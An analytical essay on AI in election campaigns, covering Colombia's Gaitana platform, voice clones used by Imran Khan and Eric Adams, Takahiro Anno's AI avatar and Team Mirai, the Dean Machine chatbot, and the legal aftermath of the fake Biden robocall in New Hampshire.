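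Software can copy some of this, such as the separate subjects and the invitation to everyone to speak, but a majority vote is a poor substitute for consensus. A fisherman who objects at a meeting can hold out for a change to the proposal, and his neighbours have to hear him out, whereas a 51 percent majority can ignore him in a yes-or-no vote. The hundred-person rule doesn't require consensus either, because it doesn't depend on how many people object.

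Lozada and Chandran also report concerns about bias and access. International IDEA's *Desinformación electoral en Colombia* (2026) reports that 79.3 percent of Colombians over the age of five use the internet, which leaves about a fifth offline. Those people could join a discussion in their own village but not one held online. The platform would be an improvement, though, for people who have moved away for work and can't easily attend in person.

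### What a blockchain could guarantee

Aase said the platform used a blockchain because transparency and security mattered most to the team. A blockchain stores records in a series of blocks, each containing a short code calculated from the block before it. If someone alters an old record, the codes stop matching. They can recalculate all the later codes to hide the change, but anyone who kept a separate copy will see that the two versions differ.

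Gaitana's blockchain could let a member check that the platform still had her vote as she cast it, and let outsiders repeat the count. This protection depends on who keeps copies of the blockchain. Ynetnews reports that Gaitana ran on three small servers. If the blockchain existed only on those servers and the team controlled all three, the team could rewrite it and no outsider could prove it. Giving copies to rival Indigenous organisations would be a cheap remedy.

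Even a perfect blockchain could prove only that a hundred accounts had approved a proposal, not that they belonged to a hundred different people. One person with enough email addresses might be able to create them all, unless the platform checked identities. The Registraduría's protocol for polling stations on 8 March was much stricter. It required officials to take each voter's identity card, find the voter on the list for that table, and collect a signature and a fingerprint.

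Aase argued that "you cannot manipulate a hundred if you don't even know who they are". This holds fairly well for bribery, because a mining company that wants to buy votes must first find the voters. But it doesn't hold for fake voters, which anonymity makes easier to create. The project could have checked members' identities and kept their votes secret, as polling stations do, but a blockchain doesn't do this by itself. Redondo acknowledged that data security needed work.

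### The result

Gaitana won no seat. Acosta reports fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of the total for the Indigenous seat, but does not separate Redondo's votes from Rincón's. These are press figures, not the registry's count. The two Indigenous Senate seats went to the established parties MAIS and AICO, according to Colombia One's *Latest Legislative Vote Update Confirms Polarization and Fragmentation in Colombia*.

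Acosta reads the result as a sign that many people remain sceptical of the digital approach. That may be true, but there are other possible explanations. People who voted for Redondo had to give up their vote in the national Senate race when control of Congress was at stake. This could help explain her low total, but not her low share, because MAIS and AICO voters faced the same choice. Those parties were also better known, and a new list represented by a person rather than an AI might have done just as badly.

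Conditions were otherwise quite good for a protest candidate. eNCA's *Colombian right wing eyes comeback as country votes* reports that many Colombians had lost respect for Congress because of corruption scandals, and that campaigns were full of TikTok personalities and AI-generated content. Redondo presented Gaitana as a challenge to sitting politicians, and Aase said the project's aim was to prevent corruption.

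Gaitana's founders claimed over 10,000 members, but it got fewer than 3,000 votes, so at least seven in ten of the claimed members did not vote for it. Some may have been too young to vote, since its developers were as young as 14, and others may have signed up out of curiosity. If Redondo had won, all of these members could still have told him how to vote.

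## Candidates who let an AI speak for them: Imran Khan and Takahiro Anno

Imran Khan and Takahiro Anno both let software speak to voters in an imitation of their own voices. Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, used a voice clone to give speeches while he was in prison. Anno, who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, had an avatar that answered voters' questions live. Both men consented, unlike Joe Biden, whose voice was imitated in the fake New Hampshire call. Neither offered to let a machine make his decisions or promised, as Gaitana's human proxies did, to vote according to an online count.

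A voice clone reads out a finished text, so someone can check every word before the public hears it. A conversational avatar composes its answer after the voter asks a question, so nobody can approve the answer in advance, and it may commit the candidate to something he has never thought about. If the avatar voices a promise that the candidate never said himself, either some person has made that promise or nobody has, because the software can't keep a promise and doesn't suffer for breaking one.

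### Khan's speeches from prison

Khan had been in jail since August 2023 and was on trial over leaked classified documents. On 17 December his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), held an online rally and played a four-minute speech in an AI clone of his voice (Dawn, *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail*, 2023). PTI used the speech to complain that it could not hold public rallies, allege that its people were being kidnapped, and ask supporters to vote in the general election on 8 February.

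The party described roughly this procedure:

1. Khan wrote notes in prison, and his lawyers carried them out.
2. Someone expanded the notes into a full speech in his rhetorical style.
3. The team ran the text through a tool from the company ElevenLabs, which had built a clone of his voice from recordings of old speeches.
4. They played the audio over an AI-generated image of Khan, with genuine clips of him before and after.

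Accounts conflict over who wrote the script. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* says that lawyers filled it out, while *Former Pakistani Prime Minister Imran Khan Addresses Supporters from Jail* (2023) credits party members. Samaa TV, relaying the BBC, reports that Khan wrote the text himself and his lawyers approved it. It also reproduces a post by Jibran Ilyas, PTI's US-based social media chief, who thanked one colleague for fetching the notes, another for translations, and a third for staying up 36 hours to finish the job.

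If Khan wrote the whole text, the clone did little more than read it aloud. Others may have written most of it, as speechwriters often do for politicians. But a politician who delivers a speech himself has usually read it first and can cut any line he dislikes, and he makes the words his own by saying them in public. The clone allowed the speech to be delivered without Khan doing this. Near the beginning, for example, the speech included praise for PTI's social media team for a "historic attempt". That line may have come from Khan's notes, or the team may have written it about itself.

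The party labelled the recording with a caption that appeared at intervals and identified the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes", according to IBTimes UK's *Imran Khan Deploys AI Clone To Campaign From Behind Bars In Pakistan*. This is better than most content labels because it describes the source of the words as well as the voice. But "based on" is vague and could mean anything from light editing to a speech built on three bullet points. Anyone who heard only the audio would have missed the caption.

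### The victory speech

Khan's X account posted the clone's next big speech on 9 February, just after the election, with the words "AI version" (Daily Pakistan). The video lasted about a minute and carried a disclaimer, and a news report in the AI Incident Database describes the voice as mellow and slightly robotic. The speech thanked supporters for their turnout, rejected a rival victory claim by Nawaz Sharif, and said that PTI was leading in 170 seats. Official counts put candidates aligned with the party ahead, though Fortune (2024) calls the result a plurality, meaning more seats than any rival but fewer than half.

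These claims are harder to attribute to Khan than those in the December speech. Khan could have written notes about freedom weeks ahead, but the seat count and Sharif's claim were only hours old. Either somebody briefed Khan and quickly brought his reply out of prison, or the team wrote those lines for him.

Supporters could not find out how closely the speeches followed Khan's wishes. Only Khan, the people who carried his messages and the people who wrote the script knew. The post on his account proved only that whoever ran the account approved of the speech, not that Khan did. If he had objected to a line, he would have had to send the correction through the same small group. A photograph of the handwritten notes would have let outsiders compare them with the speech.

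PTI's use of the clone also made it harder to tell which other recordings to trust. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, examined a clip about PTI withdrawing from the election and noted that Khan's account had been releasing AI-generated voice messages. The day before the vote, that account posted a message that it said Khan had recorded before his arrest. By then, listeners had to distinguish between old recordings, authorised clones and possible fakes with similar voices.

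Khan made the promises in his notes. PTI's leaders made any that the scriptwriters added, because they published them and could have taken them down. Because Khan was in prison, his silence is weaker evidence that he accepted these additions than it would be for a leader who was free. In any case, the speeches could not bind the human candidates PTI's supporters elected, who ran as independents and would use their own judgement in parliament.

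### Eric Adams's calls

In 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, used AI to produce robocalls in several languages he doesn't speak, including Mandarin. The calls advertised city hiring events, so they were government business rather than campaigning. Calma (2023), citing the local news site The City, reports "thousands" of calls in Spanish, over 250 in Yiddish, over 160 in Mandarin, 89 in Cantonese and 23 in Haitian Creole.

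The messages in Adams's robocalls, such as invitations to hiring events, clearly came from the city. *Mayor Adams uses AI-generated robocalls to pass himself off to New Yorkers* (2023) quotes him telling reporters that "once you put the script in", the software could produce it in any language in his voice.

The voice misled people. The Associated Press (2023) reported that the calls did not disclose that AI had generated them or that Adams speaks only English. Adams said that people stopped him in the street to tell him they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. He never said he did, but he knew the calls gave that impression, so he is responsible for it. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a surveillance watchdog group, said the mayor was "making deepfakes of himself" (Governing, *The mayor is making deepfakes of himself*, 2023).

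A reasonable defence of the calls is that residents who speak little English need to hear about jobs too, and nobody objects when a city hires an interpreter. But an interpreter has a different voice, so listeners know that someone else chose the words. One sentence at the start of each call would have made that clear. Adams also could not check the translations by listening to them. If the Yiddish version had promised a job instead of an interview, he would have made the mistake in his own voice without noticing, and the city would have had to correct it.

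### How AI Anno answered voters

Two human candidates in the July 2024 Tokyo governor's race, which also included "AI Mayor", used AI versions of themselves. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the incumbent, Yuriko Koike, posted a video in which "AI Yuriko" listed her achievements and promoted her policies. The video was more like Khan's speeches than Anno's avatar was, although Koike used AI because she was busy rather than imprisoned. Anno's avatar, AI Anno, took questions.

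Anno was a 33-year-old software engineer and science fiction writer with no party behind him. People could type questions in the comments of a round-the-clock YouTube stream, and his avatar, AI Anno, would answer aloud. They could also call a phone line, which a speaker in a transcript on SayIt describes as a way for senior citizens to talk to a clone of Anno's voice. AI Anno was therefore a campaign agent as well as an avatar. It would have been illegal in Brazil, where the rules ban simulated conversation with a candidate.

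The designers tried to limit AI Anno to what Anno had already said. *The Birth Story of AI Anno*, a summary of a talk by people who worked on the system, describes four stages. The system searched the campaign's stored material, applied a filter, generated an answer with the language model GPT-4, and checked the answer for hallucinations, or false statements made up by the model. On the phone, it also made small interjections so that callers didn't wait in silence.

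The material it searched was mainly Anno's manifesto, which did not answer every question. The team used the unanswered questions to expand what the avatar could talk about. 志水, one of the campaign's engineers, writes in the post *GPT-4o + LangChain によるカテゴリ生成とカテゴリ分類* that knowledgeable people had skimmed the questions and suggested categories, but these did not cover everything. The team therefore had a language model read all the unanswered questions and propose better categories. People then looked through the sorted questions and wrote standard answers with the help of experts.

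Anno's avatar handles promises sensibly, because a person makes each new commitment. If the avatar has no information on whether Anno supports something, it declines to answer until a human decides, and can then repeat that decision.

The system could still go wrong in between. Suppose a manifesto promises more help for families with young children, and a father asks whether he will qualify. If the system answers "yes", it adds a detail that nobody in the campaign has decided, even though the answer sounds faithful to the text. A check for hallucinations might well miss this, because the answer doesn't contradict anything.

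AI Anno answered so many questions that some errors of this kind were likely. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports 8,600 questions over 17 days, while *The Birth Story of AI Anno* reports about 7,400 over 16 days. At the usual daily rate, the extra day would explain less than half of the difference, so the two may have counted different things. If one answer in a hundred had gone beyond the manifesto, voters would have heard between 70 and 90 promises that Anno had never made.

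Those promises would have been Anno's, because he chose to put the avatar in front of voters, in his own voice and under his own name, and he gained from the attention. A candidate whose press secretary misspeaks is in the same position. He can correct her, but he can't deny any responsibility for what she said, and the public may take her at her word until he corrects her. Campaign promises bind politicians mostly through embarrassment and lost votes, so the question is whether voters can fairly hold the avatar's answer against Anno.

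An avatar's mistakes are harder to correct than a press secretary's, though, because a press secretary usually speaks to reporters, who will print the correction. Anno's team or his opponents could at least spot an error on the public YouTube stream. A caller who got the same wrong answer by telephone may have been the only person to hear it, and would probably never have heard the correction.

### How voters' comments reached the manifesto

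Anno wanted the avatar to be part of a two-way exchange. When he announced his candidacy in June 2024, he said that candidates had used election periods to broadcast their views, and that technology could help them use those periods to hear other people's. He called this "broad listening", according to a machine translation of the press conference titled *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* (2024), which gets his surname wrong.

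Anno posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to one another's code, and invited the public to edit it. In 15 days people sent more than 100 proposals and the team accepted about 85, according to *colab conf*, a set of notes on a talk he gave later. Schneier and Sanders report 87 accepted changes, some of which were technical updates. One user proposed public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that is dangerous to babies, and saw it in the manifesto a day later.

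Few voters know how to use GitHub, however, which limited participation to a technical minority, according to the notes. So the team built Idobata, a chatbot that discusses policy with users and files their proposals for them. In 2025, the team received about 9,700 suggestions for the first manifesto of Anno's new party, Team Mirai, and accepted 348.

Schneier and Sanders also report that 98 percent of the suggestions came through the chatbot, and that the party accepted only 190 of these. The chatbot made it much easier to send a suggestion, but the party accepted about 2 percent of those sent through it, compared with roughly four-fifths of the couple of hundred that came by other routes. The others may have been better prepared, and some may have been routine fixes by people close to the party.

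Whether that is a failure depends on what the party had offered. Under Gaitana's scheme, enough support was supposed to determine a legislator's vote. Anno decides which proposals to accept, so one good suggestion can outweigh a thousand bad ones. He told Schneier and Sanders that he doesn't use the tools to count votes, because participants are self-selected and the AI may distort what they said. Participants have to trust that he considers their suggestions fairly, though they can see on GitHub which ones he accepted.

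The party has since added a tool in which an AI interviews people about an issue and asks follow-up questions. By December 2025 its dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews and about 5,000 hours. That averages over half an hour each, but Schneier and Sanders say most conversations are short, so the total probably includes idle time. For a bill to shrink the Diet, Japan's parliament, an AI summarised more than 36,000 messages in 13 findings. The summary cited individual comments, so readers could check it against the interviews, which the party publishes anonymously.

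Another Team Mirai platform explains bills before the Diet and collects opinions on them. Anno told HuffPost Korea in August 2026 that the party had used these comments to ask questions in the Diet, and that the government's answers had shifted policy. He also admitted that one person can currently submit many opinions, and he plans to connect the platform to Japan's national identity number system. The same fix could have helped Gaitana's platform. Team Mirai needs it less urgently, since fake opinions could mislead its legislators but would not bind them.

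### Team Mirai's results in 2025 and 2026

Anno came fifth of 56 candidates in Tokyo, with 154,638 votes, or 2.3 percent. *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election* (Nishio, 2024) calls this the highest total ever for a candidate in their thirties. In July 2025, two months after it was founded, Team Mirai received more than 1.5 million votes nationally, and Anno won a seat in the upper house.

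Team Mirai did much better in the lower house election of 8 February 2026. It received 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 percent, according to Asia Times (2026), and won 11 seats after aiming for five. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) shows that all 11 came from proportional representation, in which people vote for a party, rather than from single-seat constituencies. The governing Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house.

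No AI candidate has come close to this, but Team Mirai's voters elected a group of mostly young engineers and entrepreneurs who had promised to use AI, not an AI itself. The party did unusually well among people with no party loyalty, winning 11 percent of their proportional votes, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy*. Some may have liked the chatbots, while others may have wanted lower social insurance premiums or just a party that didn't insult its opponents.

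Team Mirai's campaign collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions through an app that it advertised as a manifesto that speaks for itself. (HuffPost Korea gives 25,000 questions and answers, perhaps from an earlier count.) After this feedback, the party kept its contrarian position on the sales tax, the biggest issue of the election. Anno opposes cutting the tax because it pays for social security, because big spenders would gain most, and because a later government would struggle to raise it again. He would rather pay benefits to people on low incomes. Voters who disagree can hold him responsible, because he can't attribute the decision to the software.

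### The Dean Machine

In April 2026 Clark Dean, a businessman running in the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, launched a chatbot called the Dean Machine, after his high school nickname. It is unrelated to Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips. The campaign called it "first-of-its-kind" in its announcement, *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches “Dean Machine”* (PR Newswire, 2026), although AI Anno had done much the same in another race for governor two years earlier.

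The chatbot clearly identifies itself as an AI. Its greeting on the campaign website, below Clark Dean for Governor's *Their Voice, Your Vote*, includes the words "I'm not Clark" and describes the chatbot as an "AI Persona" trained on Dean's words, values and positions. According to the announcement, the tool does not represent direct, personal communication from Dean.

It was less clear who was speaking in the chatbot's answers. When someone brought up Dean's low poll numbers and told the chatbot to be honest about his chances, it replied, "If I lose having made that case honestly, I can live with that" (*Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Here "I" can only mean Dean, since the software wasn't running for office, even though "I" meant the software in the greeting.

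The remark is harmless, and Dean might well have said it. But suppose the chatbot had told a homeowner, "I will never let your property tax go up." The campaign could point to its disclaimer and truthfully reply that this wasn't a personal communication from Dean. That would be a weak excuse, because Dean had invited voters to rely on the tool by presenting it as a place to get "straight answers about where I stand". A voter could learn from the disclaimer that Dean didn't write the answer, but not that it might misstate his position. If the campaign thinks it might, it should say so plainly.

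The campaign could have avoided some of this by having the chatbot refer to Dean in the third person and link each answer to something he had written. His team already planned to review incoming questions, so it could also have read the answers and publicly corrected the bad ones.

Dean received 7,080 votes in the May primary, or 0.8 percent, according to Critical Report's *Former Atlanta Mayor Keisha Lance Bottoms Set as Democratic Nominee*. He was a long shot before the chatbot existed, so the result is weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

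### A penguin as party leader

Shinji Ishimaru, who came second in the Tokyo race in which Anno came fifth, also later founded a party, Path to Rebirth, but it did far worse than Anno's Team Mirai. All 42 of its candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election of June 2025, all ten lost in the upper house election in July, and Ishimaru quit. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to replace him and announced in September that the new leader would be an AI with a penguin avatar. He planned to "have it make decisions for the party", according to Tokyo Weekender.

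The penguin resembles VIC more than AI Anno. In remarks carried by The Blaze, Okumura explained that he would be the formal head because the law requires a natural person, and he described his actual role as the AI's assistant. But the penguin's position was a party office, not an elected one. Its powers were also narrower than the word "leader" suggests. It would decide matters such as how to divide the party's resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities, according to TRT World's *Japan political party turns to AI leadership after founder quits* (2025).

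One can ask whether the software represents Khan, Anno or Dean accurately, but the penguin has no human original whose views it could misstate. If it announced that every candidate would receive a million yen, the party couldn't dismiss this as a misquotation and would have to either pay or overrule its leader.

Okumura would still have to answer for that decision, and a member who thought the penguin had shared out the money unfairly would have to complain to him. Lau and Asada's *AI have a dream?* reports that he won the leadership race as a human candidate, and he chose to hand his decisions to software. He hoped the software could eventually make all of the party's decisions, more precisely than humans.

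## The fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats received a phone call in which Joe Biden seemed to ask them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and arranged for someone to clone the president's voice without his consent.

Kramer then faced three legal actions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, fined him $6 million. New Hampshire prosecuted him on 22 counts, but a jury acquitted him of all of them. Three voters and a civic group sued him and won after he failed to appear in court.

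### What voters heard

The voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in the Republican primary. It said "What a bunch of malarkey," using one of Biden's favourite words, and then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." It claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again. The message ended with a number to call to stop receiving such calls.

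Voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in November. The FCC and the state's prosecutors understood the script as falsely claiming that it does. A listener could also have taken the script as bad tactical advice.

Biden wasn't on the ballot. At his request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, but the state held its primary early anyway. His supporters were asking people to write in his name, and the fake call worked against their campaign.

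### How Kramer made and sent the call

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from emails, text messages and a long interview with Kramer. On Friday he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that sends recorded calls, to send about 25,000 on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed his script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made two versions with software from ElevenLabs, whose tool also cloned Khan's voice, and sent them back by 10:13. He received $150.

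Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, making voters' phones display a false number. He wanted a New Hampshire area code because people are more likely to answer a local call. He chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, which he had found in campaign finance records, and told investigators that the choice was "a deliberate move by me". She was the treasurer of the group running the Biden write-in campaign. The League of Women Voters, a civic group that later sued Kramer, identifies her as Kathy Sullivan.

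Voice Broadcasting began calling on Sunday evening and had made 9,581 calls by 7:12. Sullivan's phone rang at about 6:17, and by eight o'clock she had received eleven calls from strangers. One woman said that President Biden had phoned her, and she asked Sullivan to take her name off the list. Sullivan left her dinner and spent the rest of the evening and the next day trying to correct the message.

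### How investigators traced it

On Monday morning Kramer texted the magician a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh". According to the magician, Kramer also said that nobody could trace a spoofed call.

The sender of a call supplies the number that appears on the screen, but each phone company knows which company or customer passed the call to it. An industry body called the Industry Traceback Group follows this chain backwards. It found that a Texas company, Lingo Telecom, had put some of the calls onto the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, which has the same owners as Life. Kramer was Voice Broadcasting's client. Life answered the FCC on 7 February, 17 days after the calls.

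Nobody needed to analyse the voice to find him, so a better clone wouldn't have protected him. But tracing a caller this way depends on every company in the chain keeping records and answering questions. It was also too slow to help voters, who had gone to the polls two weeks earlier.

The magician told his story to NBC News on 23 February, and Kramer publicly admitted his role three days later.

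### The fine and the settlement

The FCC fined Kramer in September 2024 for using a false caller ID number. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids spoofing with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, regardless of the call's content. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired a human impressionist and still used Sullivan's number, but not if he had used the voice clone with his own number.

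The FCC started from $1,000 per call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases, and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. It applied the $2,000 rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, for a total of $6 million. Counting all 9,581 calls would have brought the fine to about $19 million. The FCC gave Kramer's misuse of AI as one reason for a larger fine. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented.

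Lingo's violation involved a system meant to make spoofing harder. American phone companies grade each call to show the next company how far to trust the displayed number. An A means the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that link, and a C means it has no relationship with the caller.

Lingo carried 3,978 of the fake Biden calls and gave them all an A, the best grade available, without itself checking the number, which Kramer had copied from a public filing. In the settlement set out in the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo admitted that it had relied on a certificate from its customer Life, its own earlier research on Life and 16 years of Life's traffic.

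The FCC had proposed fining Lingo $2 million but settled for $1 million and new procedures. Lingo may now give an A only to numbers it issued itself. It must collect proof of its business customers' identities and may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency for calls. These requirements could do more than Kramer's fine to prevent another such call, because they don't depend on deterring the person behind it. But they apply only to Lingo and are due to expire in August 2027.

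### What the FCC ruled about AI voices

The FCC had also responded to the call with a general ruling, on 8 February 2024, that voices generated by current AI technology count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act requires callers who use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to have the prior express consent of the person called, unless it is an emergency or an exemption applies.

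The FCC's ruling still allows a campaign to phone supporters with an AI voice if they have agreed to receive such calls. The campaign must also follow the existing rules on identifying the caller and letting people opt out, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* explains. The FCC's own press release encouraged people to think the ruling was a ban. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes its headline, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", and points out that the ruling doesn't go that far. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice-Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA as Artificial/Pre-Recorded* (2024) makes the same correction to media reports and adds that telemarketers need written consent.

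The ruling made little difference to Kramer's call, which was prerecorded and would have needed consent with any voice. It matters more for AI campaign agents that talk on the phone. Because they generate their replies during the call, their operators could have argued that the calls weren't prerecorded and that Congress didn't mean such fluent voices when it wrote "artificial".

This requirement calls for consent from the person who answers the phone and does not protect the person whose voice the software copies. If 10,000 Democrats had agreed to recorded calls from Kramer, he could have played them the fake Biden message without breaking the requirement, though other laws would still have applied.

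Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC didn't accuse Kramer or Lingo of violating the act. The voters who sued Kramer did allege violations of it.

### The acquittal

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, each punishable by up to a year in jail. Several county attorneys brought the charges, and the courts combined them into one trial in Belknap County, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

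Kramer admitted arranging the calls. He testified that people using AI in campaigns often phoned him, that the lack of rules worried him, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking, according to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). In an earlier radio interview, he had compared himself to someone who gets past airport security to expose its flaws.

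His behaviour at the time doesn't fit this story very well. A security tester reports the flaw after getting through, but Kramer kept quiet for five weeks and spoke up only after the magician named him. The magician also said he had been asked to delete their emails. But if Kramer wanted regulators to pay attention, he succeeded, since the FCC issued a ruling on AI voices within three weeks of the calls.

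A good motive wouldn't by itself have been much of a defence, and his lawyers had two better arguments:

- The primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. The state's voter suppression law therefore didn't apply.
- Kramer had not impersonated a candidate. The recording never gave Biden's name, and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

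The first argument sounds odd because New Hampshire held the vote and Biden won it, but the party had threatened not to seat the state's delegates, so Kramer could at least say that on 21 January the result might have counted for nothing. The party later dropped the threat. In the second argument, the point about the name is weak, since people can recognise a president by his voice. The point about candidacy is stronger, because a defendant charged with impersonating a candidate can fairly ask whether the term covers someone who never entered the race.

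On 13 June 2025, the jury found Kramer not guilty on every count. Jurors don't have to give reasons, so nobody can tell which argument persuaded them, or whether they believed his account. Legislators could close the gap the defence pointed to by protecting anyone voters can elect, including by write-in.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League and three voters, James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich, sued in federal court in March 2024. They eventually named Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting as defendants. The court refused them a preliminary injunction, an order that would have restrained the defendants during the case. The League settled with all three companies in the spring of 2025.

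Lingo left the case by agreement in March. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a court order dated 23 May, in which they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Consent Judgment*, 2025). They must obtain a signed statement for each number a client wants to display, and an employee must listen to every recording before it goes out. If the employee finds a spoofed number or a threatening message, the companies must drop the client without a refund and alert the authorities.

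An employee who listened to Kramer's recording under this system would have had strong reasons to stop it. The voice sounded like President Biden's, but a consultant had booked the calls two days before a primary and attached a phone number belonging to Biden's supporters.

Kramer never responded to the lawsuit. A defendant who ignores a civil case concedes the facts alleged in the complaint, and the court can then enter a default judgment without a trial. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended a default judgment in a *Report and Recommendation* (2025) dated 17 October. Nobody objected, and District Judge Steven McAuliffe approved the recommendation in a brief *Order* (2025) on 20 November.

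The court found Kramer liable on all four claims:

1. He had attempted to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, which the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids.
2. He had used an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, in breach of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act.
3. He had left out the names of the call's sponsor and payer, which New Hampshire requires in recorded political messages.
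4. He had knowingly misrepresented where a political call came from, which another New Hampshire law forbids.

The acquittal didn't prevent any of this, because the civil claims rested on different laws and the plaintiffs only had to show that they were more likely right than not. The defence's arguments from the criminal trial would also have been less useful in the civil case. For example, the New Hampshire law on misrepresenting a call's origin covers calls with any information about a candidate or party, so Kramer would have gained little by saying that Biden hadn't entered the primary.

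None of the three voters believed that Biden was calling, and all three voted. The court still counted them as victims because the Voting Rights Act covers attempts. Each was entitled to $500 under the telephone act and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, for a total of $2,500. The court tripled this to $7,500 because Kramer acted knowingly.

The judgment also permanently bars Kramer from five kinds of conduct anywhere in the United States. He may not, for instance, autodial election calls that use a convincing fake of someone's voice without that person's consent. Unlike the FCC's ruling on consent, this order protects the person imitated, but it binds only Kramer.

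The ruling is a somewhat weaker precedent than the League of Women Voters suggested when it called it a "critical precedent", because nobody argued Kramer's side. The court also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree. And the call seems more like a trick than a threat, so a defendant who appeared in court could have disputed whether it intimidated or coerced anyone. The court had earlier found the League's theory plausible, when Life and Voice Broadcasting asked it to dismiss the case, but it never tested the theory at trial.

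### Who paid

Kramer owes the government a $6 million fine and the three voters a total of $22,500, plus interest. He told the Associated Press after his acquittal that he would not pay the fine, and there is no sign that he has paid either sum. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which would have to go to court to collect it.

Lingo agreed to pay its $1 million in four instalments, the last due in August 2025. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, described the company as "ultimately paying $1,000,000" in September 2024, when only the first $100,000 had fallen due. Lingo probably paid the rest, because missing an instalment would have made the whole balance due at once, with interest. Life and Voice Broadcasting paid no damages under their judgment, and each side paid its own legal costs.

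The best-documented payment in the whole affair is the magician's $150. Kramer's father sent it over Venmo, and the FCC has the screenshot.

### Proposals to make callers disclose AI

In August 2024 the FCC proposed a rule that callers using an AI-generated voice must say so at the start of each call. Callers asking for consent to automated calls or texts would also have to disclose that these may include AI-generated ones. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), defines an AI-generated call broadly enough to cover both a recording like Kramer's and software that holds a conversation. It applies only to outgoing calls, so it would not cover a line that voters ring themselves, like AI Anno's. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls would be exempt from the consent and identification requirements.

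The rule would have worked well for Adams's multilingual calls, which lacked the required disclosure. It would have been less effective against Kramer, who had already hidden his identity and was unlikely to disclose that the voice was fake. At most, it would have let the FCC fine him for another violation.

In comments published by the privacy group EPIC, three consumer advocacy organisations called the spoken disclosure unwarranted for many calls that use generative AI. The FCC also asked whether the disclosure would add anything, since callers using artificial voices already have to identify themselves. It probably wouldn't add much to a pharmacy reminder, but it would be useful in a call that uses a politician's voice, because the caller's name alone doesn't tell listeners whether the politician spoke the words.

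There is no clear sign that the FCC has adopted or withdrawn the proposal. Brendan Carr, who voted for it in 2024 according to RCR Wireless, now chairs the agency, but its recent robocall work has focused on other measures. The "fresh approach" that the FCC (2025) announced in October would show people the caller's verified name and whether a call comes from abroad, and the announcement doesn't mention AI. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), from April, presented proposals on how phone companies vet their customers. A second statement with the same title (2026), from July, accompanied proposals on call authentication and a database of companies' anti-robocall plans. These might well have caught Kramer's spoofed number, but they wouldn't tell a voter that a voice is synthetic. Some states have meanwhile passed their own disclosure laws.

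In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, chose to issue an interpretive rule on AI rather than write a new regulation. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads existing law. Federal law bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently pretending to speak for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent. It also bars anyone from fraudulently posing as a candidate or party to raise money. The commission holds that both bans apply whatever technology people use, including AI.

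Even on this reading, the law probably wouldn't apply to Kramer. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but he said he was hired to get Phillips onto the ballot in two other states and that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. The campaign also denied any involvement. If that is true, Kramer wasn't acting as a candidate's agent. He also never asked anyone for money.

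### What a label would have changed

If Kramer's recording had begun with "This is an AI imitation of President Biden," anyone who heard and believed that statement would have known that Biden wasn't speaking, and the advice to save one's vote would have lost most of its authority. But the advice would have been just as misleading, Sullivan's phone would still have rung through dinner, and voters still wouldn't have known that Kramer was behind the call.

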